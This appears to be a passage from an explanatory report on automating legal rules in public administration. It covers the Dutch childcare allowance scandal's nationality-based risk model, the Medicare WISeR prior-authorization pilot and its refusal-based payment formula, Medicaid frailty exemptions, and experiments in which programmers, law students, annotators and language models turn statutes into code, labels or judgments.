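According to the auditors, staff at the collection centre set the thresholds, and a regional office of the tax administration developed this programme. Their account of both mentions no supplier, so neither a contract nor a vendor's profit explains the loss. The managers' minutes do show a pressure similar to that of a service level. Managers compared the number of new requests with the number staff had completed, and dropping the assessment immediately improved that comparison.

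### The risk classification model

In 2013, Toeslagen introduced a separate risk classification model for childcare and rent allowances to help choose which applications to check. The model played no direct part in setting the debt thresholds or applying the label.

The model was trained on past applications that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. It used several dozen indicators to give a risk score to each new application or change to an existing one. Staff then examined as many of the highest-scoring applications as staffing allowed. If they had time for 500, they examined the 500 with the highest scores, even if those applications were only slightly likely to contain a mistake. A high score therefore showed how an application ranked against others and was not evidence that a parent had done anything wrong.

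Experts in checking childcare and rent allowances helped choose the original indicators, but nobody recorded the experience behind their choices. Toeslagen used an indicator only if it had a demonstrable statistical link with incorrect applications. One indicator was whether somebody had failed to pay health insurance premiums, and another was whether the applicant was Dutch. Auditdienst Rijk found no documents showing that anyone had checked the indicators against the law.

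The indicators thus had to pass a statistical test, but there is no record of a legal one. Even a real correlation between nationality and mistakes does not make it lawful to single people out by nationality. For example, foreign applicants might make more mistakes because the forms are in Dutch, and a model would pick up that pattern without distinguishing confusion from fraud.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that Toeslagen's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. Toeslagen needed to know whether applicants were living in the country lawfully, but it could have checked that without using their nationality as a sign of risk. The authority also objected that Toeslagen had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and used nationality when looking for organised fraud. In 2021, the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

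Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described the model's use of nationality as racial profiling. It reported that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores, and that the officials who examined the selected files did not learn why a score was high. An official who knows only that a family's score is high cannot discount a bad reason for it, and may search harder for a mistake.

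It is less clear how much of the harm came from the model. Auditdienst Rijk examined 25 letters to people whom the model had selected over childcare allowance, and Toeslagen did not demand more documents than usual in any of them. It did so in 37 of 65 letters to people on a watch list kept by its fraud team, and in 8 of 11 letters that followed tip-offs. The auditors had searched for particular kinds of letter, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how common the demands were. The auditors also did not examine the burden on families whom the model selected repeatedly.

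But even an ordinary request for documents was dangerous while the all-or-nothing rule applied. A family the model selected had to prove every payment and could lose the full allowance over one missing receipt. If the parents stopped answering letters, staff could later treat their silence as gross negligence. The model exposed foreign families to these consequences more often, even without any accusation of fraud.

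### The inquiries and compensation

A parliamentary committee published its report on the scandal, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. It concluded that the government, Parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

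That conclusion fits the sequence of decisions better than an explanation centred on one algorithm. Parliament passed a law without a hardship clause, the Council of State interpreted it in the harshest way, and the tax administration used the resulting debts to judge people's conduct. Banning the risk model in 2013 would have left all three decisions in place.

Victims of the scandal generally receive at least €30,000 in compensation. According to Belastingdienst, wrongly labelled parents qualify if Toeslagen had demanded back at least €1,500 in childcare allowance. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

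## Medical tests handed to contractors in Medicare and Medicaid

Since January 2026, technology companies have received a share of the savings when they refuse requests for certain treatments in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. In the Dutch case, no supplier earned money when officials blamed parents for their debts. Medicaid will also soon apply a new medical test, because states must decide which adults are too ill to meet a work requirement.

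### "Reasonable and necessary"

The Social Security Act generally bars Medicare from paying for care that is not "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". Congress did not define the phrase. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, adopted a general definition in January 2021 but repealed it that November, before it took effect.

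In practice, reviewers decide many cases using narrower documents. CMS publishes national coverage determinations that set conditions for particular treatments, and the private insurers that process Medicare claims in each region publish local ones. For example, the national determination on electrical nerve stimulators allows an implant for chronic pain only as a "late resort". Other treatments must have failed or be unsuitable for the patient, and a temporary electrode must have relieved the pain. A reviewer can easily check for the temporary electrode, but must still judge whether other treatments were unsuitable.

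An administrative law judge hearing an appeal must follow a national coverage determination but can depart from a local one. A patient denied coverage under a local determination can therefore argue that the treatment is reasonable and necessary in their case.

The companies work under a pilot called WISeR. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) limited the pilot to services that already had public coverage criteria, including steroid injections for back pain, fusion of bones in the neck, and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. CMS also tried to leave out services that would endanger a patient if delayed.

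The companies start from fairly detailed criteria, but that could change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about WISeR and obtained a planning document from June 2025. The ideas for later years in that document included cancer treatment, air ambulances and medications without public coverage criteria. For those medications, a company might have to apply the statute's phrase with very little guidance.

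### How a review works

WISeR covers six states and runs until the end of 2031. According to WEDI (2025), a health IT industry group, CMS assigned Texas to Cohere Health, New Jersey to Genzeon, Oklahoma to Humata Health and Ohio to Innovaccer. Zyter reviews requests in Arizona, and Virtix Health reviews them in Washington.

A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the steps.

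1. The company checks that the request concerns a listed service, an eligible provider and a valid patient number. If not, it dismisses the request without considering medical need.
2. Software and clinicians compare the patient's records with documentation requirements, which come from the coverage determinations.
3. If the records meet the criteria, the company issues an approval that lasts 120 days.
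4. If they do not, a clinician must review the request before the company refuses it.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

The companies are supposed to apply the documentation requirements uniformly, which should help them treat like cases alike. But they judge whether the records prove a medical need, and records can be incomplete. A company may refuse a request for a patient who spent six months in physiotherapy because the doctor never recorded it. It can also refuse a request because of technical errors. Medicare already required doctors to document medical need, so this gap existed before WISeR, but WISeR applies the requirement to many more cases.

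Doctors can also treat the patient first and submit a claim. The company then asks for medical records, and the regional contractor denies the claim if none arrive within 45 days. In a presentation to Ohio doctors, *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), Innovaccer reported "high volumes of returned mail" and said it no longer accepted mailed records for these reviews. Michigan's unemployment agency had treated a missing reply as evidence against people who might never have received its letters. A clinic is easier to reach than a former claimant, but its failure to reply is still weak evidence that a treatment was unnecessary.

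### Clinicians and software

When CMS (2025) announced the pilot, it promised that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final decision to refuse. The guide does not require a clinician's review before an approval. This difference is sensible because a wrong approval costs Medicare money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain.

The protection depends on how independently the clinicians decide. EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions, and Michigan's examiners added little when they had to follow the computer's rules. CMS could test this by hiding the software's recommendation from some clinicians and comparing how often each group refuses coverage.

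The companies also produce their own working versions of the criteria. Innovaccer told the doctors that it had tuned its AI to find specific information in patients' charts and "refined clinical criteria based on provider feedback". CMS says WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage criteria, so Innovaccer presumably meant the version its reviewers and software use. The changes may well have corrected mistakes, but without a public record linking each criterion to a coverage determination, a doctor cannot tell whether the company added or dropped a condition.

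### Agreements outside normal purchasing

CMS set up these reviews under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets the health secretary test new ways to pay for care and waive some legal requirements during the test. The companies signed "participation agreements". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS pays them from averted spending "in lieu of the traditional acquisition-based approach". General federal terms for buying AI may therefore not apply.

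CMS pays its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims before payment, so they earn no more for refusing a claim than for approving it. Reviewers check fewer than 1% of Medicare claims by hand. Under WISeR, a company reviews every claim for a listed service, unless CMS has excluded it or the doctor is exempt, and the company's income depends on the result.

CMS can audit the companies, demand a plan of corrections, withhold payment or end an agreement. The public could not read the agreements until CMS released them in response to EFF's lawsuit.

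GAO also concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice announcing WISeR to Congress as a rule before it took effect, because the notice substantially affected the rights of patients and doctors. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate voted along party lines in July 2026 to defeat an attempt to end the pilot.

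### What a refusal earns

A company's payment for a refusal is

P = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient had the treatment, including most other services billed for the same day. CMS reduces B by d, the share of claims for the treatment that regional contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The company gets 25% of the rest, multiplied by q, which depends on its quality score.

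Suppose the average payment is $8,000, contractors previously denied 3% of claims, and the company has a good quality score. A refusal is then worth 8,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $1,940.

| What happens | What the company earns |
|---|---|
| It approves the request | $0 |
| It refuses, and the doctor gives up | $1,940 |
| It refuses, then approves a resubmission within 120 days | $0 |
| It refuses the original request and two resubmissions within 120 days | $1,940, paid once |
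| It refuses, the patient has the treatment anyway, and nobody appeals the denied claim | $1,940 |
| The same, but an appeal succeeds | $0; CMS takes back any payment already made |

Nobody can appeal the refusal itself. The doctor or patient can appeal only after the doctor has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. Someone has to risk the cost of an $8,000 treatment to get a hearing. If the patient goes without the treatment, the company keeps its $1,940, whether or not the patient needed it.

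CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they bear the cost of every resubmission but receive only one payment. The strength of that incentive depends on the amounts. If refusing costs the company an average of $150 more in staff time, refusing a borderline request pays better than approving it whenever the refusal has more than about an 8% chance (150 / 1,940) of standing. This calculation leaves out any effect on the quality score and the risk that CMS will intervene.

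The quality score has little effect on payment. A company that scores 85% or more receives the full payment, one that scores from 60% to 84% receives 95% of it, and one that scores lower receives 90%. In the example, the worst possible score would reduce the payment from $1,940 to $1,746. The company could make up the loss by issuing 11% more refusals that qualify for payment. As in Indiana's contract with IBM, these adjustments are small compared with the main payment, so withholding payment and ending the agreement are much stronger threats.

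In its request for applications, CMS planned to measure the accuracy and speed of decisions, the experiences of doctors and patients, and later health outcomes such as emergency visits and deaths. In describing the payment method, however, CMS mentions only accuracy and timeliness as affecting payments now, and leaves other measures for the future. If only those two measures count, a company is not paid less when patients it refused end up in hospital.

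It is also unclear whether contractors are paid for refusing a request over a technical error. The CMS guide allows such refusals, and its list of conditions for payment does not exclude them. Under the agency's shorter account, however, a refusal qualifies only if the request does not meet coverage criteria. The difference matters if a doctor abandons a sound request because of a paperwork mistake.

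CMS wants to reduce waste but pays for refusals as a proxy, so the formula also pays the company nothing for requests that doctors never make. If clear criteria lead a doctor to stop giving useless injections, Medicare saves their full cost and the company earns nothing.

Doctors can earn an exemption if they submit at least ten requests and a company approves at least 90% of them. The company earns nothing by refusing an exempt doctor's requests, so it has some reason to keep doctors below the threshold. Two refusals would be enough to do that to a doctor with ten requests. But reviewing doctors whose requests nearly always qualify costs money and produces few refusals, so a company might prefer to exempt them. CMS planned to start the exemptions in Washington in July, according to the National Law Review, while Innovaccer expected to start in Ohio in early 2027.

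### The first results

Published approval rates differ widely.

| State and company | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Washington, Virtix | More refusals than approvals in the first three months |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | About 80% approved, as of August 2026 |
| Texas, Cohere | 62% approved at first, 84% after human review |

The Washington result comes from records EFF obtained. The same records show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. The Texas rates come from a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's lawsuit and summarised by AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine. The 62% may include only requests approved without waiting for a clinician. If so, the final refusal rate was 16%, not 38%.

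Innovaccer had logged 45,000 cases since May. It had dismissed about 22% and was waiting for records on about 15%. If these groups do not overlap, and the 80% approval rate applies to the remaining 28,350 cases, it refused about 5,700. Before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready, so its earliest approvals are weak evidence of medical need.

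In the same analysis, the national approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, was 92%. That is a poor benchmark for WISeR, because CMS chose the WISeR services partly for their history of waste, and even a perfect reviewer would probably refuse more requests for them. The gap between Ohio and Washington is more informative, since CMS expected the companies to apply the same national criteria. Differences in local criteria or in the requests could explain part of the gap. If they do not explain most of it, a patient's chance of approval depends on which company reviews the request, contrary to CMS's aim of consistency.

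The companies also had trouble making and communicating decisions on time. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned Virtix about "denial patterns" and blank or incomplete letters, which left doctors without the detailed explanation the guide requires. Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for its online portal.

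Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said its technical problems had not affected the clinical reviews. The letters do not show how many patients missed care they needed, but an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks.

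### What would settle the argument

CMS has good reasons to want tighter checks. Medicare usually pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more. According to one estimate cited by CMS, traditional Medicare alone spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on care with little or no benefit. Unnecessary surgery also exposes patients to avoidable harm.

Earlier programmes suggest that prior approval can reduce spending. After CMS required it for certain outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, Medicare's half-yearly spending on five kinds of procedure fell 31%, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. The pandemic and other changes may have contributed. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) also cites an evaluation of prior approval for repeated ambulance journeys,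 which found no harm to quality of care or access to it. But Medicare's regional contractors ran those programmes, so the results support prior approval in general much more than they support paying reviewers for each refusal.

WISeR also appears to have reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a JAMA study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by about 15% relative to other states, and other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients without Medicare, which may have diluted the effect. But the reductions include any procedures still in a backlog in June, and the study did not determine which patients had needed the treatments they did not receive.

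Critics object mainly to the financial incentive, the delays and the secrecy about the AI. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". These accounts show that some patients suffered, but not how often, because people with bad experiences are more likely to complain.

Appeals alone would not show how many refusals were wrong either. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 requests, 50 lead to appeals and 30 appeals succeed. The company could correctly report that appeals overturned only 3% of its refusals, while critics could correctly report that 60% of appeals succeeded. Even if every appeal reached the correct result, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 30 to 980, because nobody appealed the other 950.

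A random sample of refused requests would be much more useful. Doctors with no financial stake could review 400 of them without knowing what the company had decided, and estimate its error rate to within about five percentage points. They would need to examine or contact some patients, because the original records might be incomplete. A similar sample of approvals would show how much waste the companies miss. CMS already audits the companies' decisions, so it could publish the results by company, service and reason for refusal. It could also track whether refused patients later needed surgery or stronger painkillers.

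Congress may end the pilot before anyone has that evidence. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would bar spending on WISeR, but the bill stalled. The temporary law now funding the government expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could add the ban to the next spending bill.

### Who is "medically frail"?

In July 2025, Congress passed a law requiring many adults on Medicaid to show at least 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activity. The requirement applies mainly to people who qualified when states expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults. States had to introduce it by January 2027, but in November 2026 CMS allowed them to delay it through the end of June 2027 while they work out who qualifies for coverage and exceptions (LaPointe, 2026, *CMS gives states another 6 months to implement Medicaid work requirements*).

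The law exempts people who are "medically frail" or have special medical needs. They include people with a substance use disorder, a "disabling mental disorder" or a "serious or complex medical condition", and people whose disability significantly impairs an everyday activity such as washing or dressing. Words such as "disabling", "serious" and "significantly" leave room for judgment, so the states' systems need more definite criteria.

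Where possible, states must check the information they already have, such as Medicaid payment records, before asking people for documents. This could spare many ill people from filling in forms. The payment records contain diagnosis codes, so a state can search them automatically. But somebody has to choose which codes count, how many years to search and whether a single claim is enough.

A code often identifies an illness without recording how badly it affects the patient. A doctor might enter the same standard code, "depression, unspecified", for someone who works full time and for someone who cannot leave the house. If the code is on the state's list, the search exempts both patients; otherwise it misses both. Better software cannot tell them apart if their records are identical, as with the two Mary Does in Michigan.

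Suppose a state exempts anyone with a listed code in the past year.

| Person | What the records contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone having chemotherapy | Many claims with a listed cancer code | Exempt |
| Someone too exhausted to work, with no diagnosis | Visits coded as "fatigue" | Missed |
| A new applicant with severe epilepsy | No Medicaid claims yet | Missed |
| Someone treated at a free clinic | No claims for the illness | Missed |
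| Someone who has recovered from a serious illness | A listed code from ten months ago | Exempt |

A state can offer a form to the people its search misses. A new applicant with epilepsy could probably get a doctor to complete it. A person with unexplained exhaustion may find this harder, especially if the form includes a diagnosis box. The law's wording on disability refers to impairment in everyday activities and doesn't mention a diagnosis, so making that box mandatory would add a condition that Congress did not write.

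The number of frail people left without an exemption is F × (1 − s) × (1 − r), where F is the number of frail people, s is the share the search finds and r is the share of the others who successfully use the form. If there are 20,000 frail people, the search finds 70% of them and half of the rest successfully use the form, 3,000 would remain subject to the requirement. Some might still meet it by working, but the others could lose coverage.

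Arkansas introduced an earlier work requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed residents and reported in 2019 that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. The main difficulty was therefore proving compliance or exemption. Arkansas also checked existing data before asking people to report, so data matching alone does not solve the problem, although better matching might have helped.

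A federal court stopped the Arkansas programme in March 2019 because the health secretary had not properly considered how many people would lose coverage. That argument would not work against the new requirement, because Congress enacted it. Future lawsuits may instead challenge the notices applicants receive and the way states apply the law, as the Indiana lawsuit did.

Congress provided $200 million to help states prepare their systems, and many states rely on outside suppliers for this work. Deloitte, for example, built the eligibility system Georgia uses for a work requirement the state introduced in 2023. The 2025 law bars states from having compliance judged by the private insurers that run Medicaid plans, or by contractors with financial ties to them. Congress tried to keep companies with a stake in enrolment away from these decisions, while CMS deliberately gave the WISeR companies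 a stake in the decisions they make.

To find out whether its list of codes works, a state would have to contact a random sample of people who lost Medicaid and have an independent clinician assess whether they were frail. It cannot rely on the claims it already searches, because Medicaid stops paying for people's care once they lose coverage, which also ends the records that might have revealed a mistake. The state should do the assessments within weeks, while people can still recover their coverage before missing much treatment.

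## Experiments on turning law into code and labels

The Australian and Dutch officials who restated the law were also trying to save money or clear a backlog, so it is hard to tell how many of their mistakes came from restating it. Several research teams have studied that step separately by giving people a rule and asking them to turn it into a program or a label.

### One drive and 498 speeding tickets

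A speed limit looks easy to automate because a car is either above it or not. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue mock speeding tickets for one commute. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks to write the software, using a list of speed limits and the speeds a Toyota Prius had recorded.

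*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that programmers told to follow the letter of the law wrote code that issued 498 speeding tickets for a 66-minute drive, while those told to follow its intent wrote code that issued one. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 mph. The ticket counts are probably averages, because Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that individual programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

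Much of the difference depends on what counts as one offence. Suppose a car's computer records its speed every second. The car goes 3 mph over the limit for 20 seconds, drops to the limit for one second, then goes 3 mph over for another 20 seconds.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 40 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One for each stretch, ignoring gaps of under five seconds | 1 |
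| One for each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

A police officer with a radar gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket, so lawmakers had little reason to define what counts as a single violation. The researchers also found that the car exceeded the speed limit on hills even with cruise control set at the limit. A tolerance of a few miles per hour would excuse this, but the programmer has to choose the exact number.

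Another group of programmers received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The researchers also explained it aloud. They recommended such specifications, along with rigorous testing, to limit the variation between programs. But whoever writes the specification still has to choose between 40 tickets and one, and makes that choice for every programmer. If it is a bad choice, all the programs will produce the same wrong number of tickets.

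Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers, when asked, said they would not want to drive under their own programs, except for one who would if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. The researchers concluded that governments should be wary of outsourcing this work, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide the small details. The experiment supports the need for that authority more than the warning about outsourcing, since a government's own programmer would face the same choices. It used one short drive and students without legal training, so the gap between one ticket and 498 does not measure how much real enforcement systems differ.

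### Three coders and one shared rule

Legal training does not remove the variation. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants, who had all worked together on similar projects, to convert parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code.

The coders first had to define terms, such as "the purpose is research or study", and then combine them into if-then rules. In the first week, each worked alone on four sections that allow "fair dealing" with copyright material for purposes such as study, criticism, satire and news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting, where they agreed on the key terms for three other sections, and then wrote the rules for those sections separately.

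The researchers measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number each had written. If one coder wrote 40 rules, another wrote 60 and ten rules appeared in both sets, the score would be 10/50, or 20%. They calculated the scores before and after tidying the code by hand, which involved standardising names and tenses, removing words such as "the" and repairing rules that would not run.

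| Average agreement | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The 1.01% seems to reflect a single shared rule. Two of the three pairs of coders had no rules in common in the second week. The third pair scored 3.03%, which is about one shared rule, given that one coder had written 43 rules and the other 24.

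The meeting probably helped, but the coders worked on different sections each week, so some of the improvement may have come from differences between the sections. With only three coders, the exact percentages are a poor guide to what other teams would achieve.

The scores exaggerate how much the coders disagreed about the law, because the scores are based on the text of the code rather than its effect. For example, the Act gives copyright owners a rental right but excludes computer programs from it. One coder put the exclusion inside a single rule. Another wrote a general rule, a separate exception and a third line giving the exception priority. Both versions reach the same result but count as different. The coders also divided the law into pieces of different sizes. For one part of the section on study, one coder used a single term where another used eight.

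But complete agreement would not show that the code was right, since three coders can share a misunderstanding. The researchers had told them to encode only the sections of the statute, without the court decisions that interpret them. Witt and colleagues therefore propose a separate step in which legal experts compare the code with how courts interpret the statute. They warn that even rearranging a rule to suit the programming language can change its meaning.

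The project's coders put an asterisk in the description of any term that needed human interpretation. A program could then include the word "fair" without defining it, leaving a person to decide whether a particular use was fair. The asterisk preserves the legal test only if no later programmer replaces it with a number.

### Law students who made the test stricter

Citron and others have suggested that programmers need more legal help. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested that idea by watching 15 teams turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online questionnaire. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, all advanced students or recent graduates. The other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The teams had up to five hours and took about three on average, including a practice task.

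Bankruptcy can cancel many of a person's debts, but the excerpt lists some that survive, including certain debts for fraud and debts for child support or alimony. Student debts also survive, unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. Courts consider each of these debts separately.

That last point leaves no room for judgement, yet only two of the 15 tools handled it correctly. Some teams thought people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said this did not seem right, but was what the text appeared to mean. Other teams believed anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. Their tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user might never learn about relief from a student loan.

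A tester who tried each kind of debt separately would miss this mistake. With three kinds of debt, there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. A tool that stops at the first "yes" gives complete advice only to people with none of these debts or just one kind, which covers four of the eight combinations. With n kinds of debt, it handles n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations, so the share it handles correctly shrinks as the list grows.

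The experiment shows that programmers can get even Hart's settled core wrong, because they first have to recognise it. The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students.

"Undue hardship" is open-textured, and US courts apply two main tests for it. Most use the stricter *Brunner* test, which requires debtors to prove that they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. The other lets judges consider all relevant circumstances. The teams dealt with the phrase in five ways.

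| What the tool did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so that no student debt could be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Asked users whether they faced it | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Applied a narrower version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Told users to consult a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The six tools that repeated the phrase kept the statute's wording but left the judgement to users, who would probably not know what courts look for. The law students knew the phrase was ambiguous, but most believed a computer needed definite categories. Many therefore replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not poor by that measure. Another team asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities. Judges have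 allowed debtors more than this, including small pleasures such as a pet.

In this case, the people who best understood the law narrowed it without pressure from a vendor or a savings target. They expected the software to need a stricter test, so they wrote one in advance. Escher and colleagues suggest that researchers investigate whether resolving ambiguity in software regularly makes the law harsher. Their experiment used only one statute, so it cannot settle that question.

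In the survey, 84% of the computer scientists said they would put their tool on a legal advice website, and 79% said court clerks without legal training could use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students agreed to put theirs on a website, but none agreed to let clerks use it to decide cases.

Working closely together seemed to help. In the one mixed team whose tool handled the debts correctly, the law student learned how the program's files fitted together and wrote instructions in a form close to code. But in half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. Both computer scientists who discussed the law at length with their partners refused to let their tools decide cases.

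The experiment is too small to show whether adding a lawyer reduces errors. One of six teams with a law student succeeded, compared with one of nine without, and a single extra success in either group would change the comparison greatly. The participants were mostly students with a few hours to spend. Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets, long timelines and standard engineering practices.

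### Asking for facts or asking for a judgement

Many newer systems learn from labelled examples, so no programmer writes out the test. The instructions given to the people who label the examples partly serve as the specification. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) examined whether the wording of those instructions matters.

The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meals policy, a rule about dogs in a block of flats and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group answered whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. If a person reported any of the features, the researchers recorded a violation.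 The other group read the code, answered whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons. Each item was judged by twenty people from each group.

People who judged only the facts produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result, because an item breaks the code if it has a prohibited feature. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on average for the meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments.

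The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals on which people disagreed most about the facts. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of the forum comments.

The researchers checked some simpler explanations for the gap. People who judge facts might lack context, so the researchers told another group what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office. A significant gap remained. It made no significant difference whether people were asked if an item complied with the code or if it broke the code, or whether they gave their judgement before or after their reasons.

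Balagopalan and colleagues think that people may give the benefit of the doubt when their answer accuses someone. A wrong answer about a dog's size is only a wrong description, while a wrong answer about whether the dog breaks the rules could cost somebody their home. In decision theory, someone who wants to minimise the expected harm should find a violation only if its probability exceeds

a / (a + m)

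where a is the harm of a wrong accusation and m is the harm of a missed violation. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong accusation is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. On this explanation, changing the question from "is this dog large?" to "does this dog break the rule?" raises the standard of proof, although the rule stays the same.

Suppose 12 of 20 people say a dog is large, but only eight of another 20 say it breaks the rule. If the system records the majority view, the dog's owner is in breach based on the first group's answers but not the second's.

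The researchers also trained some models on the factual labels and others on the direct judgements, then tested both against new direct judgements. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. On average, the loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching a small language model from factual labels to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the factual labels improved it by only 2.1%.

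A supplier's labelling instructions therefore have legal weight. A supplier building a fraud detector could ask annotators whether a claimant's reported wages differ from the employer's figures, or whether the claimant committed fraud. The first question is easier and cheaper to answer, but it omits intent, as MiDAS did. The second includes intent, but annotators who don't know the legal definition will supply their own. If the test set also used factual labels, the buyer would miss the problem, as with the wrong labels in the park example. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to disclose the questions they asked annotators, and users to test models on direct judgements from their own setting.

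The more lenient answers may have been wrong. The codes prohibited certain features, so a strict reader could say that people who saw a large dog and excused it misapplied the rule. The researchers treat direct judgements as the target because the systems are supposed to reproduce human judgement, but they leave open whether people should settle the facts before judging. For a real statute, that depends on the law, and paid annotators have no authority to decide it. The invented codes also didn't involve people's mental states and had no consequences for anyone, so the gap in a real fraud case could be larger or smaller.

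### Language models as coders and judges

Large language models can read a statute in English, so they might avoid the mistakes of programmers who never looked at the exceptions. Researchers at Georgetown University tested several models on food stamp and Medicaid rules in *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025). The models wrote better code when the policy was simple and the prompt was detailed. They could also extract rules from policy documents with a well-designed template, but people still had to check the results.

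A template can cause the same loss that the model was supposed to prevent. If the template has a field for the income limit but none for exceptional circumstances, a model that fills it in perfectly will still leave out the exception. Checking the code against the template would not reveal the omission.

Other researchers ask a model to decide the case directly, without writing code. *Judge AI* (Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. GPT-4o followed precedent and was largely unaffected by sympathy, whereas the judges responded to it. Changing the prompt did not make the model behave more like the judges.

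In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the newer GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. The model reached the legally correct answer every time, far more often than the federal judges who had decided the same case. This is an improvement for people who want courts to apply the law regardless of who is likeable. The improvement is less clear for a test such as "undue hardship", where the court has to assess the debtor's personal circumstances.

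Jonathan Choi tested models on questions of legal interpretation in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) and found that their answers varied with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. An official's reading of a statute can vary too, but an agency that uses one prompt for every case applies the effect of that prompt's wording to everyone.

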